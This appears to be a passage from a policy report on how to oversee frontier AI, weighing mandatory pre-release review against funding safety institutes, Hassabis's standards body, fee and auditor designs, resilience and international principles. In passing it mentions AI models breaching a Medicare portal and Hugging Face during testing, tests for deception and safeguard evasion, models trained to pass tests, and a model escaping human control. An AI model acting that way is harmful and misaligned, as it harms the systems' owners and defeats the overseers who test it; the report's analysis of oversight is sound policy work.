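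A US reviewer has no practical way to demand Zhipu's records or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Congress could regulate American companies that host or use foreign models, which would cover a company like Airbnb, though customized and renamed copies are hard to trace. Such rules could not reach a criminal running a model on rented computers abroad. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks, according to public reports that the chairs cite.

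Reviewing American models could be useful because the most capable models are still American. Reviewers who found a dangerous ability in one of them could warn banks and software companies several months before an open model had the same ability. The warning would be useful only if they acted on it in that time.

Review could damage competition most in American open-weight models. The chairs say the United States has no competitive alternative at the price and performance that customers want. Reviewers have good reason to be strict with models that developers cannot recall after release. But if this discouraged American developers from releasing open models, customers who wanted to run and modify their own would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones. A lighter test for open models well below the frontier would reduce this problem, since blocking a model that is weaker than those already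 available does little for safety.

Developers could also try to avoid the law by moving their work abroad, but whether that worked would depend on how the law was written. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, so moving the head office to another country would not help a company that still wanted customers in New York. A limit on training would be easier to escape if it applied only to data centers in the United States.

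### What might developers and customers gain?

Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promises developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company about to spend $1 billion on a training run would benefit from knowing in advance what it must show before release. Some parts of the bill offer this kind of predictability. For example, changes to its thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication, according to PolicyRisk. But its cost-benefit test leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment, and a mandatory law can be as unpredictable as no law if nobody knows how officials will apply it.

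Customers might also trust reviewed models more. The Future Society reports concerns that the unpredictability of general-purpose models could discourage European companies from building on them. A shared review could save money. If 500 banks each spent $200,000 checking the same model, they would spend $100 million in total, and one good audit could replace part of that work.

The saving would probably be small under most current proposals, though, because they concentrate on catastrophic risks. A bank wants to know whether a model will give a customer the wrong interest rate, and an IVO that has spent six months studying biological weapons risks can't answer that.

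The gain from avoiding serious incidents could be much larger. *AI Governance through Markets* considers an incident that reduces a company's value by 2 percent, which would be $20 billion for a developer worth $1 trillion. A review that lowered the yearly chance of such an incident by 0.1 percentage points would save that developer $20 million a year on average, enough to pay for a thorough audit. This estimate leaves out harm to anyone else and assumes that the review works, which is the hardest part to establish.

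Customers also benefit from avoiding abrupt restrictions. A planned 19-day wait before launch would have been much easier for them to handle than suddenly losing Fable 5.

### Is the funding route free of these costs?

Funding an institute seems to hinder innovation much less than mandatory review, because developers can refuse to take part. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) recommends voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release and warns that mandatory sign-off would become a bottleneck and a source of political leverage. Loesel cites China, where a light requirement to register algorithms, introduced in 2022, grew into a system in which officials withhold approval from AI services they consider ideologically unsuitable.

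China's requirement that developers get approval for AI services offered to the public is a serious warning about free speech. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American frontier, which suggests that approval need not slow innovation much. But they have also had state support and American models to copy, so their success doesn't show that approval is harmless.

The Fable 5 order and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, both within two months of Loesel's article, showed that political leverage can also exist without a licensing law. By Epoch's date, the general release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days after the limited one, a delay equivalent to about half a point on the index. Voluntary testing can therefore delay a release about as much as a short mandatory review would, without giving the developer a deadline or an appeal.

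Shared tests help companies directly. Suppose a good test for biological risks costs $3 million to develop. If five developers each build their own, they spend $15 million and get results that nobody can compare. An institute can build one test and let startups use it for free. Startups probably gain the most, since OpenAI can afford its own tests. Institutes can also test foreign open models without permission, so increasing CAISI's funding would be an easier way to get Kimi K3 tested than mandating review. Companies such as Airbnb would benefit only if CAISI could publish its findings.

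Consortia can spread the same benefits, but cooperation between competitors has risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the AI industry is already highly concentrated. Rivals that share a method for testing models are unlikely to harm customers. If they also agree on when to release their models, customers may have to wait longer and have no competitor to turn to, and competition authorities could reasonably object. A government that wanted developers to coordinate a delay would need to clarify when this was lawful.

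The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan for CAISI would cost only about 25 cents a year for each American. The plan also needs about 150 specialists, who are harder to find than the money. Some would come from safety teams at AI companies or from university research, so hiring them would be a net benefit only if their work at CAISI were more useful than the work they left.

Relying on funding alone could do the most harm if nobody tests for a risk, or if a developer knows about one and ignores it. Suppose such a risk has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and the government responds by stopping all new releases for six months. The average loss is 0.14 points of the trend a year, equal to a delay of less than four days. On these numbers, a mandatory 14-day wait for every model would delay users' progress more than it saved, even if it prevented every disaster. The chance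 of a disaster would have to be nearly 8 percent a year for the two delays to be equal.

So a possible political backlash is a fairly weak reason to delay every model, unless the backlash would last for years. The harm the disaster would do to people is a much stronger reason, and the index doesn't measure it.

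## Can the two routes be combined, and in what order?

Most of the serious plans from the second half of 2026 combine the two routes. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three of the main federal proposals on frontier AI in early December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up testing, and would let the government block dangerous models. People still disagree about the order. Some want to hire and train reviewers before review becomes mandatory. Others expect that review will never become mandatory if the funding comes first.

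### Reviewers first, or rules first?

Mandatory review achieves little if nobody is competent to carry it out. An overworked official might run outdated tests and pass the model. This could be worse than having no review, because customers and legislators might trust the result. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

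Good tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build the test responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, or 20 to 40 percent of CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

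People who want rules first worry that legislators who fund the institutes will then put off passing rules. A senator who has voted to triple CAISI's budget can tell voters that Congress has acted, and developers can say that everyone should wait for the results. A weak law could have the same effect. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation.

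Evaluators also need access to AI developers. A contributor to Tech Policy Press who helped assemble an evaluation team writes that it had neither the funding nor the access to work inside frontier developers. More money would not have given the team that access.

The best evidence for funding first would be a mandatory system that failed because its reviewers lacked skill or time. For example, they might miss most of their deadlines, or pass models in which a better-staffed team then found serious faults. The EU is the obvious place to look, because the European Commission has had enforcement powers over frontier developers since August 2026. If it has evaluated hardly any models by late 2027 because it couldn't hire the staff, that would support funding first.

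The history of drug regulation counts somewhat against the view that funding must come first. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market three decades before Congress let it charge companies for reviews. A mandate can therefore work before the extra money arrives, though users may wait a long time for good products.

The record so far is mixed on whether funding replaces regulation. That fear would look justified if places with well-funded institutes passed binding rules later than others, or if lawmakers cited voluntary testing when they voted against such rules. Britain has a much larger institute than the United States and still has no dedicated AI law. But California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws (compared by AEI) while CAISI was testing models by agreement.

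Australia, which also has an AI safety institute, is now moving toward compulsory review. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for a regulator, rapid incident reporting and mandatory independent evaluations, with legislation expected in early 2027. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal triggered the announcement. With so few cases, accidents and party politics may explain moves toward compulsory review better than institutes' budgets do.

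The three American proposals suggest that a public institute can become the basis for a mandate. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors had outlined the bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

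The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act rely on IVOs instead. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

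A single law can provide for both reviewers and rules, with different starting dates. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the recent rate of progress, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 21 points in that time, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5. Congress could shorten the wait by funding CAISI's recruitment now, before deciding what the reviewers will be able to block.

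### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The best-known plan for starting with voluntary review and making it compulsory later comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that the US government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. The body would need substantial funding to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

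The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Weaker models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. Once the process was "shown to be effective and robust", the government could quickly make it compulsory, and a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

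Hassabis expects developers to help design the first tests. Later, the body would build its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The plan copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Member fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

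FINRA is a less reassuring model than it first appears, for two reasons. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so they can't leave when they dislike a decision. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms. A body funded equally by five AI developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so each developer would have much more influence over it than a typical member firm has over FINRA.

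The proposal was popular in the industry. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it, along with Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman also praised it. A company risks little by praising a voluntary scheme, so the endorsements are better evidence of the proposal's political chances than of whether it would work.

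According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favored a stronger option, a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release.

### Who would decide that the voluntary phase is over?

Hassabis doesn't say who would judge whether the testing process was effective, what evidence they would need, or when they would have to decide. This matters because people may never all agree that the tests are good enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that frontier assessment has no settled science. A certificate can also go out of date when a developer changes the system. A developer that didn't want compulsory review could cite either problem as a reason to wait.

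A voluntary phase could also produce misleading evidence. The developers most willing to submit their models may be those with the least to hide, so a good record with volunteers wouldn't show that the tests could catch a developer that was hiding something.

A fixed date would be safer because whoever wanted to postpone the rules would have to justify doing so. For instance, Congress could make review compulsory on 1 January 2028 unless the Commerce Secretary reported in writing that the tests were not ready, and allow only one six-month delay.

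The other main objection is capture. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public members than industry members on its board. But critics worry that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest, and that a board can gradually lose its public focus while still meeting this rule.

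Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, said the biggest US labs were using safety as cover for a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A body that sets benchmarks could unintentionally favor its founders, because they would contribute most of the early expertise. The seats for open-source developers would help only if those members had enough votes and staff to challenge a technical proposal.

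### What has become of the proposal?

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, reports that the White House considered a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It adds that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

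In September the three companies were planning to set up the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan covers standards for testing before release, incident reporting and auditor certification. The founders had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

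The plan has lost the federal supervision that was supposed to make industry funding acceptable. This is probably the clearest evidence for the fear that a voluntary body can replace binding rules, since the White House made further action conditional on an agreement within the industry. The companies may still produce useful standards that a regulator could adopt later, but they would have designed them without anyone outside the industry having the power to reject them.

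The White House has also set deadlines under the voluntary accord it signed with six companies in September. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to check, and they have no deadline for finishing.

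### Other ways to combine money and power

A compulsory review could get its money and its authority from different places. The table compares Hassabis's original design with three alternatives.

| Design | Who pays? | Who decides? | What protects the reviewer from developers? | What protects it from politicians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | Mostly developers | The body, under federal oversight | Independent board members and, later, secret tests | Money from outside the federal budget |
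| Public reviewer funded by fees | Developers, through a compulsory charge | A government agency | The charge is due whatever the result | Less reliance on yearly appropriations |
| Accredited private auditors with a public backstop | Taxpayers for public examiners; developers for private ones | The government | A common fund, income caps, rotation and limits on job moves | Criteria in statute and quick court review |
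| Review triggered by a capability test | Developers or taxpayers | Whoever sets the test and the passing score | Secret tests and repeat checks by another team | Published criteria and a separate body to apply them |

Developers could easily afford the fees for a public reviewer. If five developers split the Institute for Progress's $84 million budget for CAISI equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. The risk is that companies could press for faster reviews whenever the law setting the fees needs renewal. They have that opportunity at the FDA, where Congress renews drug fees every five years after the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A permanent charge based on a published formula would weaken that pressure. It wouldn't stop a president from replacing the agency's head, so the head would also need a fixed term.

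ARI's plan has the most safeguards against pressure from developers. It would bring in private auditors for one area of risk at a time, and only after an official certified that enough of them were qualified. Both government and private teams would rotate, and there would be limits on staff moving between reviewers and developers. If two examinations of the same developer differed markedly, there would be a further review.

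Both ARI and Hassabis would wait for evidence of readiness before moving to the next phase. Under ARI's plan, government examiners carry out compulsory reviews until private auditors are good enough, whereas under Hassabis's, review stays voluntary until there is agreement that his tests work. ARI's version seems better for anyone who thinks the risks are urgent, although it depends on the government hiring good examiners quickly. Congress would also have to renew the whole system after nine years, which would let it fix mistakes but also give developers a set date to lobby for ending the system.

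If review were mandatory only above a certain capability level, the people who wrote the capability test would control who faced review. Hassabis would let developers help write the early tests, so they could influence which of their models needed review. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes President Trump's voluntary testing order for combining roles in a similar way. A law could have one body choose the test and another run it.

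The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral sources pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. This division is sensible because a developer gains less from influencing shared tools than from influencing the definitions. However, a government that provided the neutral funding would need to keep its own officials from changing the definitions for political reasons.

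### Should more of the money go to resilience?

Both routes focus on AI models and their developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is the ability of hospitals, banks, public agencies and everyone else to withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them.

The three researchers expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend institutional reform as well as resilience.

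If they are right about resilience, a government should spend some of its AI safety money on repairing old software, improving security at water and power companies, detecting disease outbreaks sooner and staffing the offices that receive incident reports. These defenses would also work against open models that no reviewer can recall. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the value of such defenses. According to Tech Policy Press, the company had already found the intruder and shut it out by the time OpenAI traced the attack to one of its own tests, five days later.

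Resilience is expensive because so many organizations need it. If the government divided $84 million among the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, each would get about $14,000, which wouldn't pay for one security specialist. Cutting CAISI's budget to fund resilience would therefore do little good, and could do harm if defenders lost early warning of what new models can do. It would be better to add money for resilience and require CAISI to pass useful findings to the people who have to fix the problems.

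Resilience also has limits. A company can repair a software flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer. Resilience would help even less against a model that escaped human control and could adapt to people's defenses. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely has good reason to spend more on preventing dangerous training and release.

Which route should come first also depends on how fast change is expected to be, and many arguments about institutional design are partly about that forecast. If organizations take years to adopt new AI, governments have more time to train reviewers before making review compulsory. But if AI is about to automate its own development, even the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait could be far too long.

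### International principles or national laws?

Governments face the same question about order internationally. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Several more proposals followed in November.

| Proposal | What does it include? | What is still missing? |
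|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, and the signatures of the US, China, Google and Meta |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Agreement from governments |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Agreement from other G20 members |

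Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The shared alerts may be its most useful part, since Australia took months to learn about the Medicare breach. But the words "where appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing isn't needed.

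UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a more ambitious timetable of one year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very short for a global agreement with independent oversight, especially when President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Governments could more realistically use the year to agree on smaller things, such as what counts as a serious incident and which office in each country receives incident reports.

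Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on the Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office presents the compact as a way to ensure that people always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

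Burnham's order has some advantages. Common principles would make it easier for countries to accept one another's test results and give developers less reason to avoid Britain. UK AISI also gives Britain more technical credibility in the negotiations than most countries have. But the G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call, so a text that both would accept may be vague. If Burnham waits for an agreement in late 2027, a British law probably won't take effect before 2028.

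An international principle also can't make a developer hand over a model unless some country turns it into law. Britain could negotiate and legislate at the same time, starting with a narrow bill giving UK AISI a legal right to test models before release. Australia's plan is closer to this, as its government expects to have legislation in early 2027. That could give other countries a working example before the G20 has agreed on the principles.
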